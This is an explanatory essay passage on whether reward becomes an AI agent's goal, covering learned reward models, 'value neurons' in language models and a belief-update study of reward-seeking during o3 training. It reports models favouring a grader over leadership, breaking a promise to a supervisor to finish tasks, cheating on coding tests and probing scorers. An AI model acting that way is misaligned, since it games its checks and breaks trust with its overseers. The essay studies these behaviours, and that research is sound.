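The argument about the button assumes that the agent isn't already thinking about reward when training begins. This is plausible for a robot that starts with random behaviour, but a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and reward hacking before it receives any reward. If it sometimes reasons about what a grader will reward, and this earns it more reward, training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed what happens when pretraining comes first. He has since dropped the claim that reward-seeking would have to start before an agent knew about reward, and now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did.

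Varied training makes this more of a concern. If a model trains on both mazes and sonnets, thoughts about either task help only with that task, but thoughts about the grader could help with both, so training might strengthen them more often. Turner mentions this possibility, although he notes that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

His evidence from human behaviour is mixed too. He thinks people usually don't wirehead because they have learned to care about things like their dogs. But he concedes in a footnote that most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure. By his own definition, this brings them slightly closer to being reward optimisers, if pleasure is the right counterpart of reward. He says he doesn't know whether it is.

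Whether reward is an agent's target also depends on the algorithm. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer gwern objected that reward is the target for many reinforcement-learning algorithms. The objection is strongest for agents that plan. An agent that searches through possible actions for the one with the highest predicted reward has reward as its target by design, whatever its earlier training strengthened.

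Much of the dispute comes from using "target" in two senses. A training algorithm can search for policies that earn more reward, while the policy it finds aims at something else. *Two notions of a goal* points out that once training stops, the search ends and the agent only selects actions. If an agent keeps learning, as people do, feedback continues to shape it while it acts.

### Agents with a learned reward model

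REINFORCE needs a reward for what the model has just done, and something outside the model can supply it. A planning agent has to compare futures that haven't happened, which have no reward yet, so it needs an evaluator that runs while it plans.

Outside games like chess, it's hard to write an evaluator by hand, even for an agent that scores its model of the world as Hibbard's agents do. A function that instead counts paperclips in camera images misses them whenever the agent looks away, and may break if the camera is replaced. One solution is to train a network on examples of situations and their ratings. This learned reward model then estimates how good a new situation is.

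An agent of this kind has an identifiable evaluator, which can be wrong. As with the faulty paperclip chip, the agent's planner will tend to find situations the evaluator overrates, often ones unlike any in the training examples. The planner can also exploit errors in a learned model of the world, even if the evaluator is perfect.

Learning the evaluator during the agent's life creates other problems. An agent that starts out badly receives little reward, and its reward model may learn to rate everything as bad, including good actions that the agent then never tries. A run of success can make the model overrate bad situations, and performance then declines. Designers can force the agent to explore, or penalise it for straying too far from a policy they trust.

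Optimists argue that a learned evaluator should generalise about as well as the rest of the agent, because both are neural networks trained in similar ways. If the planner did cause the evaluator to make nonsensical judgements, they expect the agent's behaviour to become incoherent before it became dangerous. Critics reply that an agent can pursue a nonsensical goal coherently. For example, if the evaluator comes to depend on the sensor readings instead of what they represent, the agent can still plan effectively to control its sensors.

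### Looking for an evaluator inside a language model

The reward in Africa and Ting's Control condition comes from a program outside the language model, and training doesn't require the model to contain an evaluator. The model might still have learned to predict how well it is doing.

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for such predictions. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, and they call each position in the list a neuron. They trained a small network, or probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model would answer correctly, and removed the inputs that the probe relied on least. The probe worked about as well with under 1% of the neurons as with all of them, even when applied before the model had written any of its answer.

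They call these value neurons. They also found neurons, named after dopamine, that track changes in the chance of success. The activity of these neurons peaks when a paragraph of reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer, for example from 0.3 to 0.8, and dips when the model makes a logical mistake.

To test whether the model depends on the value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time. One model's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers. When they zeroed random neurons instead, it scored 74.6%. In one of the layers, zeroing the value neurons hardly affected performance on questions that only required recalling facts.

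A value neuron in this sense predicts success, so it could be an evaluator, but only if it also helps the model choose between options. The drop in accuracy is consistent with this, but zeroing important neurons can damage a network in many ways. In one layer, zeroing neurons picked by a general measure of importance also cut accuracy, to 48.2%. Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary and say that the value neurons may overlap with neurons that are simply very active. A more direct test would be to raise the predicted value of one line of reasoning and check whether the model becomes more likely to pursue it.

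Confirming that the model has an evaluator of this kind wouldn't show whether the model cares about reward, because the probe was trained to predict correct answers, and in these tests a correct answer and a high reward are the same thing.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, pull the two apart. They fine-tune one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. A second copy reads documents with the preferences reversed. They then measure

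Gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the leadership prefers them

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the leadership's. Both sets of documents give the grader and the leadership opposite preferences, because if they gave only the grader's preference, the model might treat it as everyone's. Stating the preferences in a prompt works less well, since capable models may recognise the test and give the answer the tester seems to want.

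To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method usually identified whom each model was trained to please, though the user-pleasing model appeared slightly inclined to please the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

They then applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. Its choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

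A further test was about honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the leadership and the grader wanted opposite things. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Learning that the grader wanted the task done changed the late model's behaviour little, because it had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. It may have assumed all along that the grader wanted the task done.

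The results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks, and the documents may have changed more than the model's beliefs about the grader. But Redwood Research separately trained models that learned to cheat on coding tests, and these gave similar results. In one test of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

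This is much better evidence than inflated grades that training can produce pursuit of reward, because the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader wants. It also undermines the idea that thoughts about reward would be too rare for training to strengthen. It doesn't quite contradict Turner, because his reward optimiser would take reward without completing the task, whereas the late o3 model broke its promise in order to complete a task. The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

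Højmark and colleagues also describe internal evidence from Anthropic's models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of a sample of training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This result goes further than the value-neuron experiments in one respect, because it suggests that the model was using its representation of the grader to earn reward.

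METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the AI agents in one hacking incident seemed mainly to want to understand how their scorer worked. An agent might want this because it values a high score, or because it has learned that finishing a task means satisfying the scorer.
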